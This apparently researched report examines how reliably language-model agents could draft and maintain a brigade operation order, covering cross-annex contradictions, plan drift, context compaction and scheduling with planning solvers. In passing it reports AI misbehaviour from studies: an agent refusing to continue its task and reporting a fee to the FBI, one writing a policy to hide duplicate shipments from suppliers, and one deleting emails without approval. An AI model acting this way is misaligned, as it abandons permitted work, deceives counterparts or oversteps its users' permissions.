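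The article tests none of its proposals. Kim and colleagues' results support the idea for work that planners can divide, as in financial analysis, but count against it when each step depends on the last, as in Minecraft. The proposal also needs agents that actually disagree. Liikola and Blomvall expect AI to be free of institutional bias, but models learn from human writing, and in the War College exercise Donovan overlooked Taiwan just as the students did. Three copies of one model with different job titles may offer little more than one point of view. The two officers also warn that AI used mainly to simplify information could make planning more rigid, and that an enemy could manipulate the data the AI relies on.

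## Do the parts of a long operation order written by models agree with each other?

A long operation order written by models will probably contradict itself somewhere, because the same times, places and unit assignments appear in many of its parts. Public tests have not covered a complete order, so the evidence comes mainly from stories, legal files and business documents. Producing every document from one shared record removes most mismatches, but it also copies any error in that record into every document that uses it.

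### What an order contains

The base order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The mission paragraph is one sentence stating who does what, when, where and why. The execution paragraph is usually the longest and contains the concept of the operation, each unit's tasks and the instructions that several units share. Sustainment covers supply, medical care and personnel. Older manuals such as *FM 3-19.4* call it "service support".

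Most of an order's detail is in lettered annexes, which different staff sections write. In the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Officer Guide* (2011), Annex A sets out the task organization (which units work for whom), Annex B covers intelligence and Annex C covers operations. Other annexes cover subjects such as artillery, engineers and supply. Most annexes follow the same five paragraphs as the base order, so each has its own account of the situation and mission. Annexes can also have numbered appendices. Overlays show boundaries and routes on the map, and the synchronization matrix usually goes with the operations annex.

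This structure repeats the same facts many times. For the river crossing, a few of them might appear in these places:

| Fact | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Infantry start crossing at midnight | Mission, execution, matrix, and the intelligence, artillery, engineer, supply and signal annexes |
| Bridge opens at 0300 | Execution, matrix, traffic table, and the artillery, engineer, air defense and supply annexes |
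| Boundary between two battalions | Execution, overlay, and the intelligence, artillery and engineer annexes |
| Mine-clearing platoon works for the first battalion | Task organization, execution, matrix, and the engineer, supply and signal annexes |
| Tank battalion's daily fuel use | Sustainment, supply annex and its fuel appendix, traffic table |

Allied armies have long tried to keep such facts uniform. NATO's *Formats for Orders* covers in one of its five parts how staffs should write days, hours, locations and boundaries. A common format prevents some misreadings, but two annexes that follow it can still give different times for the same event.

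Suppose an order contains 50 such facts, each in eight places, or 400 copies in all. If each copy has a 99.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the order contains no discrepancies is 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or 13%. On average, an order would contain two wrong copies. Raising the chance of no discrepancies to 90% would require an error rate of about one in 3,800 copies. At the nuclear handbook's rate of three copying errors per thousand, a human staff would have a 30% chance of producing a fully consistent order before anyone checked it.

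Checking every annex against every other is slow because 20 annexes form 190 pairs. At five minutes a pair, one officer would need almost 16 hours, which is longer than the brigade's whole planning time. Comparing each annex only with the base order, as in the brigade's final check, would take 100 minutes but would miss disagreements between annexes about anything the base order leaves out.

### Why agreement differs from accuracy

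Two annexes can each be sound and still conflict. For example, the engineer annex might reserve the bridge for tanks from 0300 to 0400, while the supply annex sends fuel trucks across at 0330. An engineer and a supply officer who each checked only their own annex would find nothing wrong. Such conflicts involve no copying errors, so the calculation with 400 copies leaves them out.

An order can also be consistent and still wrong, as when every annex repeats the mistake about the road. Some evaluations therefore measure consistency and accuracy separately. *TVIR* (2026), a test of AI research reports, instructs its judge to count contradictions within a report and ignore whether its statements are true.

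A reviewer can find errors by looking for contradictions, even without knowing the correct answer. If the tanks arrive at 0400 in one annex and 0230 in another, at least one annex is wrong. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test based on legal contracts, includes conflicting deadlines, inconsistent terms and references to missing clauses, all of which could occur in an operation order.

### A system that drafts part of an order

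In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) describe a system for writing the orders that Army students receive in exercises. They divided a scenario into blocks of information, such as unit purposes, terrain and unit positions over time, and identified which blocks each paragraph of an order depends on. A coordinating agent running on GPT-4o writes each paragraph after querying helper agents that each hold one block.

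The team generated one subsection of a corps order, the scheme of movement and maneuver, after a separate step that estimated unit positions. They printed it beside a human expert's version but did not score either text or check the generated one against the order's annexes. They conclude that the example demonstrates feasibility and accuracy, but it clearly demonstrates only feasibility.

In the expert's version, the 25th Infantry Division is the main effort and has to cross a river or similar water obstacle. The generated version never mentions the crossing and moves the division only as far as the line where the expert's attack begins. An engineer annex based on the expert's plan would therefore include bridges for a crossing that isn't in the generated version. The expert also gives approximate days for a second division's movements, which the generated version omits.

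One example can't show how often this happens, and a different plan is not necessarily a bad one. But Hans and colleagues classify this subsection as one that models can write without human verification if the inputs are accurate, and the missing crossing is a reason to doubt that. Another planning system, *IFPV* (2026), adds a validator agent and simulated combat, which test whether a plan works rather than whether its documents match.

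### Contradictions in long documents

The largest test of self-contradiction uses fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and a checking model quoted the conflicting passages for each contradiction it found. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.52 and MiniMax M1 averaged 3.4. The number of contradictions grew roughly linearly with length, although the number of pairs of statements that could conflict grows with the square of length.

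If contradictions occur independently, those rates would give GPT-5 a 57% chance of writing a 50,000-word order with no contradictions, and Sonnet 4.5 a 7% chance. Newer models may do better, but orders are probably harder to keep consistent than stories, because an order has to repeat its times in every annex that uses them, while a story can mention a date only once.

Rare errors add up in short factual documents. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a language model wrote model cards, which describe AI models in a standard format of 34 sections and subsections. Only 54% of the cards were fully correct, though the typical faulty card had one wrong section. If errors were independent, 98.2% accuracy per section would produce the same 54%. About 17% of the errors were references to files that did not exist or that the reviewers could not verify.

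References within a document can fail in the same way. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a model that cited table 19 of a paper with four tables. The equivalent in an operation order would be an instruction to follow an appendix that does not exist.

Models also introduce errors when they reorganize a document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested models on pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one pair, a model split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merged them again in date order. After a single pair of edits, the three best models had preserved 94–97% of the content on average. Basic tools for reading files and running code did not help the four models tested with them. Dividing a plan among annexes is a similar task, and even a 3% loss could remove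 several timings that units need.

### Why details disappear between specialist agents

An agent that reads only part of the material can't tell which details will matter to the others. For *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), Zhang, Yu and colleagues planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in files for legal reviews and asked three models to report problems. The researchers compared three arrangements with similar budgets: a single agent, a lead agent that had to rely on reports from workers, and a lead agent that received reports but could also read the files itself.

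| | Single agent | Lead must use workers | Lead may use workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50% | 69% | 63% |
| Lead (or single agent) had both figures | 50% | 24% | 55% |
| Final report identified the conflict | 16% | 13% | 24% |

When agents had to work as a team, they found more of the evidence but lost most of it in the workers' reports. Workers passed on both figures for only 35% of the pairs they had collectively read. This is understandable, because a revenue figure looks ordinary to an agent that hasn't seen the other version.

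The lead often missed a conflict even when it had both figures. Its final report identified 52 of 72 conflicts when one worker supplied both figures, but only 6 of 35 when they came from different workers. These groups are small, and the conflicts split between workers may have been harder to begin with. But the conflict between the tanks and fuel trucks at the bridge is also split between agents. If the engineer agent reports "bridge open from 0300, tanks have priority" and the supply agent reports "refueling starts once the bridge is open", a coordinating agent would see no problem.

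Even a single agent has difficulty keeping timings consistent. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that models contradicted themselves about which of two events came first. Sometimes a model correctly inferred how B related to A but failed to reverse the relation when answering how A related to B. A synchronization matrix contains hundreds of such relations, and many of its times depend on others. If one annex uses local time and another uses Greenwich time, correct entries for the same event will look different.

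Contradictions about time and place also tend to appear far from the facts they contradict. In the stories, the average gap was about 30% of the text for dates and geography, compared with 5% for slips in narrative perspective. Hans and colleagues found that models also confused directions when given a map described in words, so they gave the agent simplified pictures and a network of waypoints instead.

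### Three ways to produce the order

| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One model writes the whole order in a single run | Loss of detail in reports between agents | Contradictions between distant passages |
| Agents write the annexes in turn, each reading the earlier ones | Different guesses about the same missing fact | Early errors, which later annexes repeat |
| A program supplies every document with facts from one structured record | Different copies of a recorded fact | Wrong entries, and conflicts between separate entries |

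*OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It generated tickets, chat messages, reports and other documents about ten technical incidents at a simulated company. In the structured version, a conventional program kept the record of events and put the relevant facts into each prompt, so the language model controlled only the wording. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| How the documents were produced | Agreement on names and other details | Match with the source facts |
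|---|---|---|
| Separately, from the same brief | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| In sequence, with all earlier documents visible | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| From a structured record | 0.99 | 0.996 |

Writing the documents in sequence made them more consistent but hardly more accurate. If an early document contained an invented cause for the incident, later ones repeated it. A staff that judged its agents' order by how well the annexes matched could therefore become more confident in an order that was no better.

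The size of the record's advantage is less certain. Flynt compared each document with the record for the structured version, but compared the documents with each other for the other versions. The score for those other versions drops whenever two documents mention different people, even if the documents don't contradict each other. The structured version's prompts also contained more specific facts.

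A model can also write one part at a time while a program keeps track of the facts. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with stories, checking each new scene against stored facts and repairing sentences that conflicted with them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, contradictions fell from 1.07 to 0.13 per 10,000 words in stories of at least 3,000 words. The total across 20 stories fell from about ten to one, and these counts are too small to give a reliable ratio.

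For the river crossing, the record would hold one entry for the bridge's opening time, with its source, the officer responsible and whether the commander has approved it. The engineer annex, the matrix and the traffic table would all take the time from that entry. Armies already use a simple version of this when they write times relative to H-hour, the start of the operation. If the bridge opens at H+3 and H-hour moves, nobody has to recalculate the opening time in each annex.

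The record would not prevent the collision between tanks and fuel trucks if it listed their crossing times as unrelated entries. The engineers and the supply section would need to reserve their times in a single bridge schedule, which a program could then check for overlaps, much as the checker in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) found a contract in which the seller owned 100% of a company in one clause and 90% in another. The commander's intent is harder to store this way because its meaning depends on the wording.

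Suppose someone enters each of the 50 facts once, again with 99.5% accuracy, and the program copies them exactly. The chance of an order with no wrong copies rises from 13% to 78%. The average number of wrong copies is still two, because each wrong entry appears in eight places. Those errors are also harder to notice, because all eight copies agree. But officers can check 50 entries instead of 400 copies. If they catch 90% of the errors, the chance of an order with no wrong copies is 97.5%, compared with 82% if they catch the same share when checking all 400 copies.

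## How does a plan drift when agents maintain it for days?

Even a consistent brigade order starts to go out of date as soon as units move. The staff or its agents then change the plan many times a day, and mistakes in those changes add up. If an agent makes fifteen changes a day and gets each one right 99% of the time, the plan has a 22% chance of being entirely correct after ten days. The best agents of 2026 can run a simulated business for a year without breaking down, but models still lose instructions when they summarize their own history, and they damage documents they edit repeatedly.

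### After the order goes out

Each staff section keeps a running estimate, a continuously updated assessment of its area. The supply section's estimate tracks each battalion's fuel and ammunition and whether they are enough for the current plan. When the commander changes something, the staff issues a fragmentary order that gives only the new parts and marks the other paragraphs "no change". Anyone who wants the whole current plan therefore needs the original order and every fragmentary order issued since. The headquarters works around the clock, usually in two shifts, and the outgoing officers brief the incoming ones.

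Suppose the brigade stays at the river for ten days to guard the crossing while supply convoys pass to the east. An agent updates the synchronization matrix, the bridge schedule and the fuel figures, and drafts the fragmentary orders. On a typical day, a convoy arrives late, the engineers close the bridge for repairs, a battalion moves its boundary and fuel runs lower than forecast. The ban on shelling the village remains in force.

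### The arithmetic of drift

Drift is a growing gap between the agent's plan, the orders units have, and the actual situation. If the agent enters a new bridge time wrongly, its plan no longer matches the orders. If a battalion misses a fragmentary order, it acts on an old one. If a fuel convoy breaks down and nobody reports it, the plan and the orders still match each other, but neither matches the situation.

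If an agent applies each change correctly 99% of the time and handles fifteen changes a day, the chance that it has made no mistakes is 86% after one day, 47% after five and 22% after ten (0.99¹⁵⁰). After ten days, it has made 1.5 mistakes on average.

The units' copies of the plan drift too. Suppose the agent groups its changes into three fragmentary orders a day for five units, which makes 150 deliveries in ten days. If each unit receives and applies an order correctly 99.5% of the time, the chance that all 150 go right is 47%.

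The 22% estimate is too pessimistic if later changes overwrite earlier mistakes. If the 150 changes affect only 60 different facts, and each change gives the complete new value, only the latest change to each fact matters. The chance that the current plan is right is 0.99⁶⁰, or 55%. A change worded as "the convoy leaves at 0900" replaces an earlier wrong time, but one worded as "the convoy leaves an hour later" carries the mistake forward.

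### Old values and piecemeal instructions

An agent may use an old bridge time that is still in its context, even when the new one is there too. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two open Qwen models on facts that had changed. When the researchers replaced an unrelated statement with the obsolete version of a fact, both models did worse, and every answer that went from right to wrong used the obsolete value. The effect may be smaller in a military plan, because the old values in the test often matched common knowledge and the invented updates contradicted it. A model has no such reason to prefer an old bridge time.

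Instructions that arrive in pieces cause a separate problem. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), an earlier paper by Laban and others, describes an experiment with 31 instructions, each split into two to eight pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. With as few as two pieces, both models became much less reliable, although their ability fell only slightly. Those instructions were incomplete until the last piece arrived, whereas a fragmentary order changes a plan that is already complete. A fragmentary order may therefore be easier to follow, but it can also reverse something the agent has already acted on.

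### What summaries leave out

Most models cannot read ten days of reports at once, so the software periodically has a model summarize the agent's history and replaces the history with the summary. Developers call this context compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now do it routinely and well before the text reaches the model's limit, because models get less accurate as the text grows.

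Compaction is like a shift change. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) tells the model to write "a handoff summary for another agent", covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. Human handovers also lose information, but an incoming officer can telephone the outgoing one. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that whatever a summary discards no longer reaches the model for the rest of the session. The agent could look it up in a saved file, but only if something prompts it to. If the ban on shelling the village had a 95% chance of surviving each summary, and the agent summarized twice a day, it would have a 36% chance of surviving ten days.

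The method in *RECAP* keeps the original task instructions in full and summarizes most of what came later. The brigade's agent would therefore have the complete original order and a short summary of 150 changes. If the summary omitted a change, the agent would still have the old version word for word. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) tested four models and found that the length of a summary hardly depended on how much text it covered. An officer who reads only the summary cannot tell what is missing, a limitation that *Beyond Compaction* (2026) also describes.

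*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) measured how well summaries keep side constraints, which are instructions about how to do a task rather than what the task is. On a set of constraints that users had given coding agents during real work, no setting kept more than 28.6%. In one example, the summary dropped a constraint and described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. The ban on shelling the village is also a side constraint. Artillery planning can proceed without it, so a summary of the plan could easily omit it.

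Other evidence is more reassuring. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested two models that can read a million tokens at once on long, realistic tasks. They performed about equally well whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, and no alternative consistently beat letting the model write its own summary. These results are compatible with the less reassuring ones, because an agent can finish a task while breaking a rule about how to do it. In coding, the unfinished program also remains on disk for the agent to read again, whereas a commander's spoken instruction may exist only in the agent's history.

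Mittal's experiment showed that simply shortening the history does not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues distinguish between how much text a model can read at once and whether a system preserves information over time. For a ten-day plan, preserving information matters more than how much the model can read at once.

### Damage from repeated editing

Each time a model rewrites a document to change one part, it may also alter others. Laban and colleagues put each document through twenty edits, in pairs where the second edit should undo the first. The prediction in the table assumes that every pair does as much damage as the first. A large loss is a drop of at least a tenth of the score in a single pair.

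| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | Predicted after 20 edits | Observed after 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 72% | 81% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 55% | 73% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 56% | 72% | 55% |

The documents deteriorated more slowly than they would have if the average loss from the first two edits had compounded. One reason is that models edit some types of document almost perfectly and others badly, so the early average overstates the later damage to the easy types. But the damage had not stopped after 100 edits, when GPT-5.4 had preserved less than 60% of their content.

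Large losses in single edits caused about 80% of the damage. Many edits did almost no harm before one ruined a substantial part of the document. With the stronger models, most of the damage was altered rather than missing content, so a staff could not detect it by checking that every annex was still there.

Longer documents fared worse. After twenty edits, GPT-5.4 had preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 60% of those of about 10,000. A complete operation order can be several times longer than 10,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 also preserved less when it was given extra documents on the same topic that the edits did not require (72%, compared with 78% without them).

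These rates are probably too high for ordinary changes to a plan. Many of the edits reorganized a whole document, and Laban and colleagues found such edits harder than local ones. Changing one convoy time should do less damage, especially if the agent edits only that line. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools, but it gives no measurements of the reduction. It also reports that Python programs lost less than 1% on average, which is some support for keeping the plan in a structured form.

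### Agents that run for months

The longest public tests of agents involve vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated machine to stock, and charged them $2 a day. Nine models each made five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run.

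Every model had runs that went wrong, usually in the same way. The agent recorded goods as delivered on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, although they might arrive later that day. When restocking failed, the agent looked for another explanation instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. The brigade's agent could make the same first mistake by adding a convoy's fuel to the running estimate at its scheduled arrival time.

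The amount of text in the agents' memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. Across the nine models, the day the memory filled up had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.17). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

Newer models are much steadier. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year, takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and includes late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. In the first version, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 days, but the leading models in the second show no such decline. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. That is about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

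Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) observes that models misremember prices all the time, so a good balance does not prove that an agent's records are accurate. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than the older Opus 5, so a headquarters that updates its model during an operation cannot assume the new one will maintain the plan better.

An agent's goals can shift without an obvious breakdown. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. An agent may follow such a rule every day after writing it down. The brigade's agent might similarly turn one day's decision to let fuel trucks cross before ambulances into a standing priority that the commander never approved.

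An agent can also mistake the effects of its plan for evidence about the world. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about real businesses that Andon Labs has handed to agents, Petersson (2026) describes a café agent that defended its opening hours by pointing out that there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open then. Similarly, an agent whose schedule closes the river bridge from 0200 to 0400 could conclude that nobody needs the bridge during those hours because no convoy has crossed.

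### Remedies and what they cost

Version control, which programmers use to record every change to a file, is the most direct protection against editing damage, but it can't reveal a change that nobody entered. A program compares the plan before and after each edit and rejects any change to an entry that the fragmentary order does not mention. The record can keep old values for reference but mark them inactive, as *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* recommends. If an officer needs four minutes to approve each change, approving fifteen changes a day takes an hour.

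The software needs to keep constraints in a separate list and add that list to the agent's context after every summary. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a program that extracts constraints for this list. Someone also has to remove constraints that no longer apply. Otherwise, the agent might still refuse to plan fire on the village after its residents have left and the division has lifted the ban.

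The staff can also rebuild the plan at intervals from the original order and all the numbered fragmentary orders. Replacing the old version with the rebuilt one may achieve little, because an agent that reapplies 150 changes at 99% accuracy again has a 22% chance of getting them all right. Comparing the two versions is much more useful. If their errors are independent, there is only a 1.5% chance that both versions have the same change wrong, so the comparison would expose nearly every mistake. That chance is higher if the same model produced both versions. The comparison also won't reveal a fragmentary order that is missing from the file, because it will be missing from both versions.

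Only information from outside the headquarters can show that the plan no longer fits the situation. Every evening, each unit could report its position, its supplies and the number of the latest fragmentary order it holds. A battalion that has orders 14 and 16 would then know to ask for 15. If each evening's reports expose half of the mistakes still in the plan, the chance that the plan is free of mistakes after the tenth evening rises from 22% to 86%. If they expose 80%, the chance rises to 96%. But if the reports can never reveal a tenth of all mistakes, the 96% drops to 83%. Reporting also takes time from tired units, and radio transmissions can help the enemy locate them.

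After dozens of amendments, it may be better to issue a full new order so that units don't have to piece the plan together. In the brigade's timetable, writing and checking an order takes 34 staff-hours over two and a half hours, and the units then need time to read it. A new order can also contain new contradictions. At the copying accuracy assumed for the first order, it would have two wrong copies on average, compared with 1.5 mistakes from ten days of changes. Reissuing the order therefore makes most sense when a program can fill in the repeated facts from a record the staff has just checked against the units' reports, or when the mission has changed so much that most of the old order no longer applies.

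## Can models satisfy many constraints at once, and do planning programs help?

The strongest models of 2026 can satisfy many constraints at once on some planning problems, but they still fail most hard cases of the scheduling problem that most resembles a staff's movement table. A conventional planning program, which searches for a schedule by exact rules, removes most of these failures if a model describes the problem correctly. Most of the remaining errors are in the model's description.

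### Twelve trucks and one bridge

Suppose the brigade's supply section has twelve trucks and must deliver three loads to the far bank. Each load fills six trucks. Missiles must arrive by 0500, artillery shells by 0530, and wire and mines by 0900. Only the tanks can use the bridge until 0400. After that it carries one convoy at a time, in either direction, and each crossing takes 20 minutes. The drive from the bridge to the units takes 30 minutes, and so does loading or unloading. A short road from the depot to the bridge takes 40 minutes, but it has a culvert too weak for trucks carrying shells. Those trucks need the long road, which takes an hour.

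Let m and s be the minutes after midnight at which the missiles and the shells start to cross. The rules for these two loads are

m ≥ 240, s ≥ 240, m + 50 ≤ 300, s + 50 ≤ 330, |m − s| ≥ 20

The missiles have to start crossing between 0400 and 0410. If the shells went first, the missiles could not start before 0420, so the missiles have to go first. The wire has to wait until the missile trucks have come back over the bridge and reloaded.

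| Load | Trucks | Road | Leaves depot | Crosses bridge | Arrives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 1–6 | Short | 0320 | 0400–0420 | 0450 | 0500 |
| Shells | 7–12 | Long | 0320 | 0420–0440 | 0510 | 0530 |
| Wire and mines | 1–6 again | Short | 0720 | 0800–0820 | 0850 | 0900 |

Now the engineers ask to close the bridge for inspection from 0600 to 0630. The empty missile trucks reach it at 0550 and cannot clear it in time, so they wait until 0630 and the wire arrives at 0930. With the inspection at that time, no schedule meets all three deadlines, because the missiles cannot cross any earlier and no other trucks are free. Starting the inspection ten minutes later would solve the problem. To find this fix, a planner has to notice that the inspection delays trucks that start the night carrying missiles but must later deliver the wire, which is due three hours after the inspection.

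### From early failures to current scores

Language models did very badly on the first tests of this kind. PlanBench (Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023) included Blocksworld puzzles, in which the model restacks blocks one at a time. TravelPlanner (2024) asked models to plan trips of several days within a budget, and NATURAL PLAN (2024) asked them to plan trips, meetings and calendars. According to *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-4 Turbo got 0.6% of TravelPlanner's trips fully right, and every model scored below 5% on NATURAL PLAN's ten-city trips.

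Some current models have nearly solved PlanBench. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four of its task sets, with or without a conventional planner. But PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 moves or fewer. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight fields, some with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planners, with 30 minutes per task, solved 234.

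Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step and no way to correct itself would complete 200 steps only 13% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved 231 tasks after the researchers replaced every name with a random string, so it did not depend much on familiar words.

The total hides a weakness in logistics that would matter to a supply officer. In Transport, where trucks deliver packages, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30 of 45 tasks and the best planner solved 33. In Rovers, which the researchers also count as logistics and resource management, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. None of the tests covered durations or quantities, and the truck problem depends on both. The conventional planners typically finished within seconds on one processor core, so a brigade headquarters could run one on a laptop. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in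 the comparison, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

### Where strong models still fail

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested thirteen models on 1,132 scheduling problems written out in words. The models had no tools and had to reply with only the finished schedule. GPT-5.5 did best, with valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems, compared with an average of 15.2% for all the models. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all the job-shop problems, which assign operations to machines. But on project scheduling, where activities of fixed length share limited resources and some must follow others, it solved 57% of the easy problems, 23% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones.

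The truck problem is a small case of project scheduling, with trucks and the bridge as the limited resources. A movement table for a whole brigade would be much larger, although it might have more slack than the hard test problems. Sharma and Sharma ran the models on default settings and did not test extended reasoning, so the 4% probably understates what GPT-5.5 could do.

The wording of a problem also affects how well models solve it. On a matched set of 470 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 84% when the text followed a plain template and 61.5% when the researchers varied the names, phrasing and order of the constraints together, without changing the underlying problem. Five weaker models broke noticeably more or fewer rules when only the order of the constraints changed. Two divisions could therefore send the same limits in a different sequence and get movement tables of different quality.

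Valid schedules can still be poor. In the plain version, half of GPT-5.5's valid schedules were within 4.3% of the best known solution, but a few were so much worse that the average gap was 747%.

Trip planning is closer to staff work in one respect, because the agent has to look up facts before it can plan. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write minute-by-minute itineraries. A program checked eight aspects of each plan's feasibility, such as opening hours and costs, and whether the plan met all the traveler's requests. A single failure made the whole plan count as wrong. The next table uses the March 2026 scores from Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard. Its prediction is the average feasibility score raised to the eighth power, multiplied by the share of plans that met all requests.

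| Model | Average feasibility score | Plans that met all requests | Predicted fully right | Observed fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 11% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 24% | 61.5% |

Multiplying the scores on the two parts predicts the share of fully correct plans fairly well for GPT-5.2 but badly for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.2 on both parts but got far more plans fully right, so its failures must be concentrated in fewer plans. A staff that compared the two models by average score would choose the wrong one for work in which a single conflict ruins the plan.

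Qi and colleagues' own test has 533 solvable trips. GPT-5.6 got 46.2% of them fully right, and the median for the 15 agents was 6.6%. GPT-5.6 failed 53.7% of the time on needs the traveler had not stated, such as the facilities an elderly person would want. The scoring program used a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveler, so it may have marked some sensible choices as failures. GPT-5.6 met every other kind of requirement in at least 86.7% of the trips to which it applied. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) argues that agents lose track of overall limits, such as the budget, as their search results accumulate. That may still be true of weaker agents, but GPT-5.6 mostly kept to its explicit limits.

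The remaining 267 trips were impossible because a hotel did not exist, no flight served a required leg, or the budget was too small. GPT-5.6 refused 97% of them for the correct reason. That is encouraging for staff work, but a lookup or a sum is enough to find each of these causes. Finding out that an inspection at 0600 makes the wire late requires searching through possible schedules.

### Which staff work resembles these tests

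Movement tables, fuel deliveries, bridge schedules and artillery timings resemble the benchmark problems because they involve quantities, capacities and deadlines, and a program can check whether a schedule breaks a rule. The results should therefore apply to this work better than to most other parts of the plan. However, the benchmarks provide true facts, while the supply section works with estimated driving times and trucks that may break down.

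The competition tasks don't include enemy reactions, because nothing in them changes unless the planner acts. The enemy's tank company, however, will move when it learns about the bridge, and it may time its move to do the most damage to the brigade's schedule. A planning program can schedule the trucks around an expected attack at 0400, but that time comes from the intelligence estimate.

Planning programs also can't use vague goals until someone turns them into numbers. "Seize the crossing so that the second brigade can continue east" leaves out how many losses are acceptable and how much ammunition the brigade should have left. Travelers' unstated needs pose a milder version of this problem. In mission analysis, models met only a third of the requirements that called for an unstated inference.

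### A model translates and a program plans

In the first of two common designs, the language model describes the problem and a conventional program does the scheduling. The model reads the order and lists, in a formal language, the actions, their durations, the resources they use and which actions must come first. The program then searches for a schedule that obeys every rule, and the model or another program turns the result into a movement table. CADET, the Army's planning program from 2000, divided the work similarly, with officers in the model's place.

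The best-known formal language is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the types of objects and the possible actions, and another gives the starting situation and the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. For "cross the bridge", the convoy must be on the near bank and the bridge must be free, and afterwards the convoy is on the far bank. Basic PDDL treats actions as instantaneous. *A Temporal Planning Approach for Intelligent Flood Response* (2026) explains that version 2.1 added durations and quantities. That version could therefore express the 20-minute crossing.

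A scheduling solver such as Google's CP-SAT lets the model describe the problem more directly, using start times, durations and limits, much like the inequalities for m and s above.

In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared both languages with a model planning alone. They tested four small, fast models on 600 tasks of 5 to 100 actions, in which some actions could run in parallel and others had to wait. A plan counted as correct only if it included every action, satisfied every dependency and finished in the shortest possible time.

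| Method | Correct plans, all sizes | Correct plans, 100 actions | Correct finishing time, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 39% | 5% | 41% |
| Model writes PDDL 2.1 | 5% | 0% | 45% |
| Model writes for CP-SAT | 94% | 83% | 98% |

The models planning alone got 96% of the five-action tasks right. If errors had compounded at the same rate, they would have got 44% right at 100 actions, but their accuracy fell much faster. Many of the failures seem to have been incomplete or unreadable answers, since complete answers were usually right in most respects. With CP-SAT, three of the four models still exceeded 94% at 100 actions, and GPT-5-mini lowered the average.

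The PDDL row shows that a planning program does not help if the model cannot describe the problem in the program's language. To say that one action must precede another, the model has to write several matching pieces: a marker that the first action is finished, an effect that sets it, a condition that requires it and a goal. If the model leaves one out, the planner often runs anyway and returns a schedule that ignores the dependency. This is why 45% of the PDDL plans had the correct finishing time although only 5% were correct. An officer who checked only the last convoy's arrival time would have accepted about two fifths of the incorrect plans.

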